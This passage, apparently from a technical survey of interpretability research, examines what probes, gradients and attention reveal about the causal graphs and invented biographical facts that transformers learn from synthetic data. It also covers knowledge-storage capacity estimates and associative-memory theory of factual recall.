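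The training text has examples from all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, so the experiment does not show that a network can learn the upper two levels from observations alone. It also doesn't show that the network needed the interventions to find the arrows. Every arrow runs from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one, and all the noise terms have the same variance, so ordinary observations would be enough to determine every weight. The network still needed examples to learn what "do" means.

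### Reading the weights one by one

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a linear probe for each weight at each layer, using the residual stream at the last letter of the SCM's name. They trained the probes on 57,049 SCMs and tested them on another 1,000, all of which had both kinds of string in the training text. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| Weight | What it sets | Layer 3 (%) | Layer 7 (%) | Best layer (%) |
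|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_{11}$ | Constant for $V_1$ | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| $w_{22}$ | Constant for $V_2$ | 39 | 70 | 70 |
| $w_{33}$ | Constant for $V_3$ | 34 | 56 | 56 |
| $w_{44}$ | Constant for $V_4$ | 34 | 50 | 50 |
| $w_{12}$ | Arrow $V_1$ → $V_2$ | 40 | 76 | 76 |
| $w_{13}$ | Arrow $V_1$ → $V_3$ | 36 | 59 | 67 |
| $w_{14}$ | Arrow $V_1$ → $V_4$ | 35 | 45 | 65 |
| $w_{23}$ | Arrow $V_2$ → $V_3$ | 37 | 77 | 77 |
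| $w_{24}$ | Arrow $V_2$ → $V_4$ | 34 | 60 | 66 |
| $w_{34}$ | Arrow $V_3$ → $V_4$ | 38 | 69 | 69 |

The probes could read only one weight perfectly, a constant that isn't part of the graph. If errors on different arrows were independent, reading each arrow at its best layer would get the whole graph right for only about one SCM in nine.

Yet the network's answers are almost exact. When $V_4$ is neither observed nor set, a wrong value for $w_{44}$ would shift the answer for $V_4$ by 1 or 2. So the network must nearly always have used the right value or something equivalent, even though the probe for $w_{44}$ was wrong half the time.

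The probes' accuracy on the constants is close to what we would expect if the activations encoded each variable's average instead of its constant. The average of $V_1$ is $w_{11}$, so a probe could read that constant perfectly. The average of $V_2$ is $w_{22} + w_{12}w_{11}$. If this average is 2, then $w_{22}$ must be 1, but if it is 1, then $w_{22}$ could be 0 or 1. Over all the SCMs, the best guess from a variable's average would be right 70 percent of the time for $w_{22}$, 58 percent for $w_{33}$ and 52 percent for $w_{44}$. The probes scored 70, 56 and 50 percent.

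This match is only suggestive, and a probe trained to predict the averages would test the idea directly. The idea also doesn't easily explain the results for the arrows. If the activations encoded the total effect of each variable on each later one, a probe should read $w_{12}$ perfectly, because $V_1$ affects $V_2$ by only one route, but the actual probe reached 76 percent.

Even so, the example shows how a linear probe can fail on a network that has learned the complete SCM. A network that stored the averages and total effects would have enough information to determine all ten SCM weights, but recovering the weights requires multiplication, which a linear probe can't do. A nonlinear probe could. Butkus reports that both linear and MLP probes decoded the weights.

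### Rewriting one weight

To test whether the network uses the information the probes decode, Butkus and Kriegeskorte changed its activations. They queried it about the SCM ARTQ, with $V_1$ observed at −0.8 and $V_4$ at −0.3, and with $V_3$ set to 0.9. In this SCM, $w_{12}$ is 0, so $V_1$ has no direct effect on $V_2$. They used gradient descent to adjust the layer 3 activations until the probe decoded $w_{12}$ as 1.

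The answers changed to those of an SCM with the extra arrow. This is a stricter test than checking whether the output changes at all, because the answer for $V_2$ should change while those for $V_1$ and $V_3$ stay the same. The probe is also linear, so ordinary gradient descent can move the activations in only two independent directions out of 512, which makes it unlikely to produce the right answers by accident.

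Surprisingly, the edit worked at layer 3, where the probe for $w_{12}$ was right only 40 percent of the time. The network may still be looking up the SCM at that depth, so that a small edit there changes what later layers retrieve. Emneby and colleagues found that a very accurate probe can point in a direction the network doesn't use, and this may be the opposite case, where an inaccurate probe points in a direction the network does use.

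The short conference version of the paper shows this edit for only one weight of one SCM and one question. In a thread, Butkus directs readers to the full paper for more quantitative results. A convincing test would measure the average error over many SCMs and weights, and compare it with the error from edits of the same size in random directions.

### A common cause in shuffled text

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* uses the same graph in every context but varies the tokens and probabilities. A parent variable is + or − with equal probability, and each of its two children independently takes the same value with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. Each context has its own six tokens, one for each value of each variable. The training text lists the three variables in random order, so an attention link between two positions can't represent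 an arrow in the graph, as it can in Nichani and colleagues' task.

The structure appears in the token embeddings instead. Within a context, the largest differences between embeddings separate the three variables. Smaller differences separate + from − and the parent's values from the children's. The embeddings therefore partially recover the roles, since they show which variable has a different role from the other two.

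After the attention layer that combines the child tokens, the residual stream encodes a belief about the parent. To test generalisation, the researchers chose one context for each model and never trained the model to predict the parent after both children in that context. If each child matches the parent with probability 0.8, one + child makes the odds of a + parent 4 to 1, and two make them 16 to 1. But attention roughly averages the two tokens, so on its own it would leave the belief no stronger after two + children than after one.

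The final normalisation makes up for the missing confidence. When attention averages two tokens, the parts that identify the variables partly cancel, which shortens the vector. The normalisation then rescales the vector to a standard length, which enlarges the belief it encodes. In the held-out context, the vector shrank only 67 percent as much as in the others, so the models were somewhat underconfident there.

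The researchers also shifted the belief directly and checked two predictions. If the probability of a + parent rises to 0.9, the probability of a + for the remaining child should rise to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The two predictions moved together roughly as this calculation requires. This is good evidence that the models use the belief, but it doesn't recover the directions of the arrows. The graph is Markov equivalent to a chain through the parent, so the parent's exact causal role cannot be determined, as the researchers acknowledge.

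### Tables from random causal models

TabPFN is a transformer that takes a whole table as input, including some rows whose target value is known, and predicts the target for the other rows without further training. Its developers pre-trained it on synthetic tables generated from random SCMs. It never receives the graph or a label identifying it, so any information about the graph has to come from the table.

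In *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, Swelam and colleagues (2025) froze TabPFN and trained a decoder to turn its activations into a full causal graph. On tables with 5 to 20 variables, the decoder outperformed several classical search methods, and its AUROC was close to that of AVICI, a transformer trained specifically to find causal graphs. Average precision, which is more sensitive to false arrows, fell as the graphs grew. Activations from layers 4 to 6 worked best.

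The decoder has 3.6 million trainable parameters, and Swelam and colleagues trained it on about 3.2 million tables paired with their true graphs, so it may well do much of the causal discovery itself. To check, they replaced TabPFN's weights with random ones, and separately made TabPFN worse at its own task. Both changes lowered the decoder's average precision, so the pre-trained activations help, but the choice of decoder mattered about as much.

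Attention weights give a simpler test that needs no trained decoder. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) generated 300 linear SCMs with 5 to 12 variables and made the last variable in the causal order the target. They ranked the other variables by the attention weight from the target's token to each one. When the target was numeric, this ranking separated parents from non-parents with an AUROC of 0.906 at layer 4 and 0.984 at layer 10. In the last layer, parents received an average weight of 0.276, while indirect causes received 0.076, the same as variables that did not affect the target.

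The weights revealed little about the sign of an arrow. Parents that raised the target received an average weight of 0.282, and those that lowered it received 0.272. Links between the other variables were much harder to find. No single head was much better than chance, and a probe that combined all six heads reached an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.68.

A more basic problem is that the target comes last in the causal order, so it has no children. Once its direct parents are known, no other variable helps predict it. High attention to parents might therefore show only that TabPFN picks useful predictors. If the target had children, they would also help predict it, and a method that ranked variables by attention could mistake them for parents. Putting the target in the middle of the graph would test whether TabPFN distinguishes causes from effects.

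TabPFN's predictions depend on this attention. Li and colleagues increased the target's attention to variables chosen from a causal graph, which slightly improved predictions on synthetic data with a changed distribution (AUROC rose by 0.011). Choosing the variables from a random graph gave no improvement. Gupta (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, patched and ablated attention heads in the later TabPFN-2.5 on two synthetic datasets. On each dataset, one head mattered more than the others, though its layer differed between the two. Gupta's experiments locate parts of the network that matter for prediction, but not the causal graph.

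### Dependencies in arithmetic problems

In a later part of the series that includes the cfg3 experiments, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on synthetic school math problems. Each problem has its own dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to those calculated from it. The problem describes this graph in English, so it is not hidden in the way an SCM's is, but the sentences come in random order and the model has to infer some of the dependencies.

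One problem has six sentences about two schools. Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of these two numbers. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 becomes 7. Two more steps give 22 backpacks per film studio. Central High therefore has 7 × 22 = 154 backpacks, which becomes 16. The two sentences about Riverview High don't affect the answer.

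The models solved 99 percent of problems like those in training, and also solved problems that needed more steps than any training example. Their written solutions almost always left out irrelevant quantities. Probes of the models' activations suggest how they did this. Before a model wrote the first step, a probe could already predict which quantities the solution would need. Even before the model read the question, a probe could predict fairly accurately which quantities depended on which others.

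The second ability is useful, although Ye and colleagues call it unnecessary because the training solutions never list all the dependencies. When the question comes last, the model has only a limited number of layers to trace the answer back through the graph, so doing some of that work earlier would make the task easier. The probes could predict some of the models' mistakes before they appeared in the text. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the models use the information, though changing the activations would be a more direct test.

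### Weights, arrows, roles and dependence

| Experiment | Where the model gets the graph | What researchers recovered | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butkus and Kriegeskorte | Memory, using the SCM's name | Individual weights, with 50 to 100 percent accuracy | Weights of 57,049 SCMs |
| Common-cause transformers | Training, with one shape for every context | Roles of the variables and a belief about the parent | Role and value of each token |
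| Swelam and colleagues | The input table | A probability for every arrow | About 3.2 million graphs |
| Li and colleagues | The input table | The target's parents, but not their signs | None to make the ranking |
| Ye and colleagues | Sentences in the problem | Which quantities depend on which, and which the answer needs | Dependencies in training problems |

A researcher who recovers one of these can't necessarily work out the others. If A affects B and B affects C, then C depends on A whether or not an arrow also runs directly from A to C, so a complete list of dependencies can fit several graphs. A list of arrows is more informative, but answering Butkus and Kriegeskorte's counterfactual questions also requires the weights.

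## Time series with known causes: does a good forecaster reveal the graph?

In Li and colleagues' tables, the target came last in the causal order, so its best predictors were its causes. Time series have a similar order, because tomorrow's values cannot cause today's. If a model forecasts every variable from the past values of all of them, the past values it relies on might be the causes.

### Granger causality

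The economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a test in 1969. As *Neural graphical modelling in continuous-time* (2021) defines it, a series X Granger-causes a series Y if forecasts of Y get worse when the forecaster loses X's past but keeps the past of Y and of the other series. For example, let

$$X_t = M_t, \qquad Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + 0.8\,X_{t-1} + N_t,$$

where M and N are independent noise with variance 1. A forecaster with both pasts predicts Y with an error variance of 1. Without X's past, the variance rises to 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. Forecasts of X have an error variance of 1 with or without Y's past. X therefore Granger-causes Y, and Y does not Granger-cause X.

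Equations like these form a vector autoregression (VAR), and an experimenter can read the planted graph from its coefficients. *Mask2Cause* (2026), for instance, draws an arrow from one variable to another if the coefficient linking them is non-zero at any lag.

Granger causality is still only a fact about prediction, since X's past can also improve forecasts of Y when a hidden variable affects both.

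### When sensitivity to the past means an arrow

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, give conditions under which prediction and causation coincide. They make four main assumptions:

- There are no misleading hidden causes. Given a variable's true parents, any hidden influence on it must be independent of the rest of the past.
- There are no instantaneous effects. If X affected Y within a single time step, yesterday's X could predict today's Y through today's X and look like a direct cause.
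- The window is long enough. If a cause lies seven steps back and the model sees only five, more recent values may stand in for it.
- The distribution is faithful to the graph, so every parent leaves a trace in it. If X only decided whether to flip the sign of some symmetric noise, Y would have the same distribution whatever X did.

Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, variable j at lag ℓ is a parent of variable i exactly when

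$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}} \log p(X_{i,t} \mid \text{past})\right)^2\right] > 0.$$

The proof uses the fact that H is zero exactly when the distribution of the next value doesn't depend on $x_{j,t-\ell}$ once the rest of the past is known. The assumption about hidden causes guarantees this independence for any variable that is not a parent, and faithfulness rules it out for parents. In the two-series example, H is 0.64 for the arrow from X to Y, 0.25 for Y's dependence on its own past, and zero for every candidate parent of X.

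Because H accounts for the whole past, it can detect parents that pairwise measures miss. Suppose X lowers Y directly by 0.4 and raises it by 0.4 through a third series Z. The correlation between X and Y is zero, but X still improves a forecast that already uses Z. The same reasoning applies to parents that matter only in combination, such as the two parents in an exclusive-or, though the theorem covers only continuous variables.

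Wang and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to any model that fits the conditional distribution, so recovering the graph depends mainly on the data and the assumptions, not on using a transformer. A small convolutional network did about as well as their transformer in many settings. On a benchmark of realistic medical series, a two-layer MLP reached an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.724 for a simplified transformer. On traffic data, the transformer did better, with 0.703 against 0.635 for the MLP.

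The theorem also concerns the exact distribution, and a low forecasting error doesn't guarantee accurate gradients. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a perfect forecast raises the mean squared error by only 0.00005, but it can change the gradient by up to 10. Trained networks are rarely that jagged, but experiments are needed to measure how closely their gradients match the true ones.

### Reading the graph from gradients

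Wang and colleagues trained transformers with one or four layers to minimise squared error. Such a model learns only the average of the next value, so it would miss a parent that affects only the spread. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a forecast back through the network to its inputs. An input's relevance is roughly its value times the gradient of the forecast, with adjusted gradient rules for attention and normalisation. If X was 2 and Y was −1 in the example above, the forecast of Y is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the relevances of X and Y are 1.6 and −0.5. They averaged the absolute relevances over many forecasts and, for each variable, kept the k inputs with the largest averages as its parents.

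The simulations had 10 variables and lags of up to 5 steps unless stated otherwise. The table gives F1 for the transformer and three established methods. DYNOTEARS fits sparse linear equations, VAR-LiNGAM fits linear equations and uses non-Gaussian noise, and PCMCI, run here with linear tests, removes links that fail tests of conditional dependence.

| Simulated data | Transformer | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | PCMCI |
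|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Linear, lags up to 50 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Random neural networks as equations, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Linear, two graphs in turn, a million steps | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Linear, ten graphs in turn, a million steps | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
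| Linear, ten hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

On ordinary linear data, the transformer has no advantage over methods designed for linear equations. It does much better than those methods on most nonlinear data, although an F1 of 0.58 still means many wrong arrows. It also does better when the graph changes partway through the series, but ten different graphs are too many for it, even with a million time steps.

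The choice of k makes some of these scores misleading. The simulator gave each variable three parents on average, and the reported precision and recall imply that k was also 3. If so, the method would have to report 30 arrows for 10 variables. The linear graphs had only about 27, and the transformer found all of them, so its only errors were the extra arrows it had to report.

Hidden variables make this problem worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score in the last row to spurious links that the transformer learned. But with ten hidden variables, only about 13 arrows connected the observed variables, and the transformer again found them all. Even a perfect ranking would have scored about 0.6 with 30 reported arrows, so the experiment doesn't show whether hidden causes led the transformer to learn spurious links.

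The established methods ran at their default settings, without the number of parents as an input. PCMCI also found every true arrow in the basic linear data, but it reported about 25 false ones. Keeping only its three strongest links per variable might have raised its score considerably.

Raw attention showed little of the graph in the four-layer transformers, so it was a poor substitute for gradients there. In one-layer transformers it was much more accurate and agreed better with the relevance scores. This fits the results on attention as an adjacency matrix, which also depended on reading attention from a layer whose inputs had not yet been mixed.

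Wang and colleagues also shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured how much the forecast changed. The changes correlated strongly with the relevance scores. This confirms that relevance describes what the forecaster depends on, but it doesn't test the forecaster against the simulator. They also tried the readout on Chronos-2, a forecasting model pre-trained on many kinds of series. Without further training, it forecast linear data well, but the recovered graphs were noisy.

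### Five tests of a simpler readout

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure*, began with a similar hope and ended up rejecting it. Their forecaster was a Mamba model, and they read the graph from its input and output weights:

$$S = |W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}|.$$

The entry in row i and column j is supposed to measure how strongly variable j affects variable i. Early results looked excellent, so Lade and colleagues ran five tests on the method.

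They first replaced Mamba with a purely linear model, which matched or beat it on all six synthetic datasets using the same readout. On random VARs with ten variables, the linear model had an AUROC of 0.99 and Mamba 0.93. On the chaotic Lorenz system with three variables, the scores were 0.94 and 0.52. In a linear model, $W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$ is the matrix of regression coefficients, so we would expect the readout to work there.

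The next comparison was with Lasso, a linear regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. On simulated processes with 20 variables, a tuned Lasso reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.73 for the network. In a separate set of 48 comparisons with tuned linear methods, the network recovered the more accurate graph six times and never made the more accurate forecasts. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about what an excellent forecaster would reveal.

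Three further datasets covered climate, finance and Lorenz-96, a standard simulated system with a known graph. On Lorenz-96, PCMCI scored 0.986, a pairwise Granger test 0.979 and Mamba 0.722. On the climate data, the ranking depended on which arrows counted as true. The original list included arrows between an El Niño index and the Southern Oscillation Index, two series that are essentially the same signal with opposite signs. With those arrows included, the Granger test came first of six methods with 0.819. Without them, it came last with 0.605, and Mamba rose from fourth to first. The paper describes this as removing two of six arrows, although only three remain. With three true arrows among 30 possible ones, moving one true arrow from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.33.

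In the most striking early result, adding data from interventions on the data-generating process seemed to help the network more than it helped Lasso in all 12 settings, with p-values below 0.00001. But the runs with interventions also had more data, which Lade and colleagues estimate accounted for about 60 percent of the advantage. The interventions were also unusual, because they replaced a variable with fresh random noise at every step. When Lade and colleagues held the variable constant instead, the advantage was significant in only 3 of 12 settings and averaged 0.002.

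In the last test, Lade and colleagues gave classical methods the same random interventions and the same amount of data. With 30 variables, the Granger test gained 0.095 in AUROC, more than the network gained at any size. The researchers attribute the remaining gain to robustness. When an experimenter overwrites Y with noise, Y stops following its own equation, and those time steps distort the fit of a regression that treats them as ordinary data. This hurt lasso most because it fits each variable's equation separately.

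### Why the two papers don't contradict each other

Lade and colleagues' results don't refute those of Wang and colleagues, because the two groups used different methods. Lade and colleagues multiplied the first and last weight matrices, which ignores everything between them, while Wang and colleagues used relevance propagation, which follows the forecast through every layer. A deep network could carry X's influence to its forecast of Y through the middle layers even if the corresponding entry of S were zero. Lade and colleagues also tested a transformer, but they analyzed it by the same matrix multiplication.

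The studies also used different amounts of data. Lade and colleagues compared the network with tuned linear methods on series of 150 or 300 steps, and their longest real series had 1,893. Wang and colleagues used between 50,000 and a million. Flexible models need more data, and Wang and colleagues describe their transformers as "sample-hungry".

The comparisons of architectures in both papers undermine the idea that a particular architecture discovers causes. Lade and colleagues' objections to weak baselines also apply to some of the comparisons in the table above.

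### Event logs

Vehicle fault logs and medical records consist of discrete events, so their inputs can't be changed slightly to compute a gradient. In *TRACE*, Math and Lienhart (2026) compare probabilities instead. They train a next-event model on many sequences, apply it to a new one, and estimate the conditional mutual information between an earlier event and a later one. This measures how much, on average, knowing the earlier event changes the predicted probability of the later one, given the history before both. If it exceeds a threshold, they draw an arrow from the earlier event to the later one.

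Suppose fire causes smoke and smoke triggers an alarm. To test for a direct arrow from fire to alarm, TRACE replaces the smoke with random events. Fire should then no longer help to predict the alarm, so TRACE draws no arrow. But random events can produce sequences unlike any in training, and the training data barely constrain the model's predictions on such sequences.

Math and Lienhart tested TRACE on simulated sequences of 64 events with 1,000 event types, where it reached an F1 of 0.91. A Granger-style test on the same LLaMA-style model reached 0.69, and input times gradient, a close relative of Wang and colleagues' readout, reached 0.67. Attention reached 0.50, but the attention weights came from a separate BERT model, which also takes later events as input. In another experiment, TRACE's F1 stayed near 0.81 as the number of event types grew into the thousands.

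TRACE's margin over the other methods may be partly due to how Math and Lienhart defined the true arrows. They randomised an event in the simulation and counted an arrow from it to a later event if the later event's distribution changed by more than a set KL divergence. TRACE also measures changes in distributions, so this definition may favour it.

Math and Lienhart prove that TRACE recovers the graph if the information carried by each true arrow is more than twice the largest error that an imperfect model can cause. This guarantee is weak in practice. For a model with a KL divergence of 0.05 from the truth, their bound on the error is about 1.14 nats, but two yes-or-no events can share at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence would have to fall to about 0.002 before any arrow between such events could meet the condition. The experiments succeeded with much less accurate models, with good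 recovery at a normalised divergence of about 0.1. Models worse than that mostly missed true arrows rather than adding false ones.

In a later version, *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart report that TRACE beat the strongest baseline by more than 20 F1 points in simulations with 200 to 8,000 event types. They also applied it to vehicle logs with 29,100 event types, but the true graph of those faults is unknown. *seq2cause* (2026) extends the test to causes of outcomes, such as a breakdown, and still assumes no hidden causes.

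TRACE uses only a model's output probabilities, much as L* does when it extracts an automaton. It can recover planted causal arrows without labels, but it doesn't locate them inside the network.

### Text from mixtures of Markov chains

In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) ask whether language models learn the statistical properties that causal discovery needs. They prove that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from token sequences if the usual causal assumptions hold and the order of the tokens is known. They then train transformers on text from mixtures of Markov chains, in which each sequence comes from one of several chains.

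One property they tested is Markov exchangeability, which means two sequences are equally probable if they start with the same token and contain the same transitions in a different order. For example, "aabab" and "abaab" both start with a and contain one aa, two ab's and one ba. The transformers learned this property and the conditional independences of the source by ranking probabilities correctly, without matching the exact values.

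This shows that a precondition for causal discovery holds, but correct rankings may not be enough to recover a graph. Suppose a model gives the token `a` a probability of 0.6 after one history and 0.7 after another, when the true probability is 0.6 after both. The model ranks `a` first both times, but TRACE could infer a false causal arrow from the difference.

### Controls for a causal claim

Comparing the model with a simpler one that has the same readout shows whether the architecture matters, and comparing it with an untrained copy shows whether training does. Classical methods need to be tuned. They also need the same information about how many arrows to expect, unless the comparison uses a score such as AUROC that doesn't depend on a cutoff. More training runs can't replace these comparisons. Lade and colleagues went from 5 runs to 20 and only became more confident in an effect that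 came largely from extra data.

An experiment with interventions needs a control that has the same amount of data but no interventions, and the researchers should define the intervention before they run the experiment. Lade and colleagues also recommend recording why each arrow counts as true and scoring again without the doubtful ones. In a simulation, the experimenter can take the arrows directly from the equations, so the true graph doesn't depend on a test that resembles the method being evaluated.

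The simulations should also violate the assumptions one at a time. A hidden variable that affects X after one step and Y after two is a good test, because an accurate forecaster should use X to predict Y. A readout that reports an arrow from X to Y would then correctly describe the forecaster, even though the planted graph has no such arrow.

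## Invented biographies: facts that are stored but cannot be asked for

A grammar or a causal graph generates all its data from a few rules, but a model has to learn invented facts one at a time because no such rules connect them. In 2023 Allen-Zhu and Li made up 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all drawn independently at random, and a city of work determined by the employer. Nobody could guess a person's major from their university, so a model that answers correctly must have stored the fact.

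Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Each attribute has about 50 sentence templates. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the attributes always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

### Perfect recitation and failed questions

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning shows the model the question format, but the answers to the test questions appear only in the biographies.

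Before fine-tuning, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies more than 99 percent of the time, but after fine-tuning it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. Even this figure overstates how well it could recall the facts. The model got a third of the birth dates right, but these always came straight after the name in the biographies, and answering "New York" every time is enough to get 13.7 percent of the work cities right. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes over the data. Fine-tuning that changed only a small part of the weights failed too, which makes it unlikely that the model had simply forgotten the biographies.

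Rewriting the biographies made a huge difference:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered (%) |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41 |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

A model can answer most questions about people who have only one biography if other people in its training data have several. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five shuffled biographies each, accuracy on questions about the people with only one rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Adding ordinary text instead did not help.

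A model trained from the start on the biographies and half of the questions together also answered 86.6 percent of the test questions correctly, even with one biography per person. It first learned the facts in the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying for a test.

### Which words lead to the fact

Allen-Zhu and Li used two nearly linear probes to explain these results. The position probe is trained to predict all six attributes from the final-layer vector just before each attribute in a biography. The name probe is trained to predict them from the final-layer vector when the input is only the person's name.

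In the model trained on single biographies, the position probe's accuracy at predicting the employer stayed at about 2 percent until the word just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100 percent. By then the model had read the birth date, birth city, university and major in their usual order. It had apparently learned something like "the person with this birthday, university and major works at Meta" rather than "Anya works at Meta". A question that contains only the name leaves out those other details.

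With five biographies per person, each listing the attributes in shuffled order, the position probe predicted them almost perfectly from the first position, before any attribute had appeared. The attributes that precede the employer vary between biographies, so the name is the only reliable cue. When Allen-Zhu and Li kept the university just before the major and shuffled the rest, the probe predicted the major much better once the university had appeared.

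Across all versions of the data, the name probe's accuracy closely matched the share of questions answered. The probe failed on the single-biography model, which is a useful control because a probe that could memorise the answers by itself would have succeeded there too. Allen-Zhu and Li changed the training data, which moved both scores together, but they did not change any activations. An interchange intervention on the vector at the end of the name would test directly whether the model uses that vector to answer.

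### Using a fact without writing it down

In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li tested what a model can do with facts it can recall. They took a model that could give almost every birth date and 98 percent of majors, and fine-tuned it on questions that require one more step, such as whether Anya's birth month is even. For majors, they gave each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. Some models were trained to answer directly, and others were also trained on examples that included the month or major before the answer. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on 50,000 people.

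| Question | Chance (%) | Direct answer (%) | Fact written first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| What is the major's score modulo 5? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
| Which of two majors has the higher score? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

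Training on examples with the fact written out did little to help the model answer without writing it first. Even after 2.5 million training examples, the model compared majors barely better than chance when answering directly. When it wrote the fact first, nearly all of its errors came from recall. With 10,000 people in the fine-tuning data, it wrote the correct month 91.0 percent of the time. If it had guessed on the rest, it would have judged whether the month was odd or even with 95.5 percent accuracy, close to the actual 94.2 percent.

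Allen-Zhu and Li call this weakness inherent to language models. Their results for months support a milder conclusion, because the model learned to answer directly but needed thousands of examples to learn a rule that covers only twelve months.

The models did worse when they had to identify a person from their attributes. Even when given all six attributes and asked only for the first name, they scored close to zero unless some attributes had come before the name in training. This is an instance of the wider problem of reversing facts. Writing out steps can help if the training text contains information that lets the model work backwards. For example, GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number and subtracting one.

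### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) also measured how many facts a model can store. Leaving out the name, the random choices behind one biography amount to

$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits},$$

for the pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The work city adds nothing. A model that has learned only how common each value is gets no credit, and a model that predicts every value with certainty gets all 47.6 bits. Partial knowledge counts in proportion to the reduction in loss. With one million people, each name adds about 7.3 bits, which makes 55 million bits in total.

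After the models had seen each fact 1,000 times, their capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3. This held from 1 million to 500 million parameters. A model with about 31 million parameters should therefore be able to store the million people almost perfectly. Several conditions changed the estimate:

- With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.
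- Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits cost almost nothing, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7.
- When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits, so it gives the range as 2 to 4 bits.

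These figures measure storage in the wording of the biographies. A model trained 1,000 times on one biography of each person also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but it could use almost none of those facts to answer questions.

### A memory built from overlapping facts

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show how weights could store so much. Give each input x a random vector $e_x$ of length 1 and each answer y a random vector $u_y$, all with d entries. If f(x) is the correct answer for x, a single matrix can store all the pairs:

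$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^\top, \qquad W e_x = u_{f(x)}+\sum_{x'\neq x}(e_{x'}^\top e_x)\,u_{f(x')}.$$

The first term on the right is the correct answer, and the sum is interference from the other facts. Two random vectors of this kind have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt d$ in magnitude, so each of N facts adds roughly 1/d to the score of a given wrong answer, with a random sign. The total is about $\sqrt N/d$, while the correct answer scores about 1. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 facts, a typical wrong answer has a score of magnitude 0.1, and the highest scores about 0.4. The matrix therefore returns the right answer, even though at most 1,000 vectors can be at right angles to one another. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of facts can grow almost in proportion to d², the number of entries in W, if no two inputs share an answer. A similar memory in a wide enough MLP allows shared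 answers.

A question about Anya's major combines a subject ("Anya") with a relation ("major"). In one construction, attention picks out both tokens from the surrounding text and adds their vectors, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer. Another construction uses only attention: "Anya" raises the scores of all her attributes, "major" raises the scores of all majors, and only Communications gets both increases. The attention-only construction is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without MLP layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures.

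When Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on this task, the number of facts the models could store grew linearly with the number of parameters, and attention parameters could substitute for MLP parameters. The theory leaves out logarithmic factors, so it does not explain why the figure is 2. It is also not known whether large models store facts this way. If they do, no single weight holds a fact, because every entry of W is a sum over all the facts, and reading out one fact requires the vector for its subject.

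### Learning to look facts up

A model has to learn this kind of lookup before it can learn many facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies that never repeated. Its loss on the attributes soon fell to the level expected from predicting with only the overall frequency of each value. The loss stayed there for a time nearly proportional to the number of people before the model began to learn who had which attributes.

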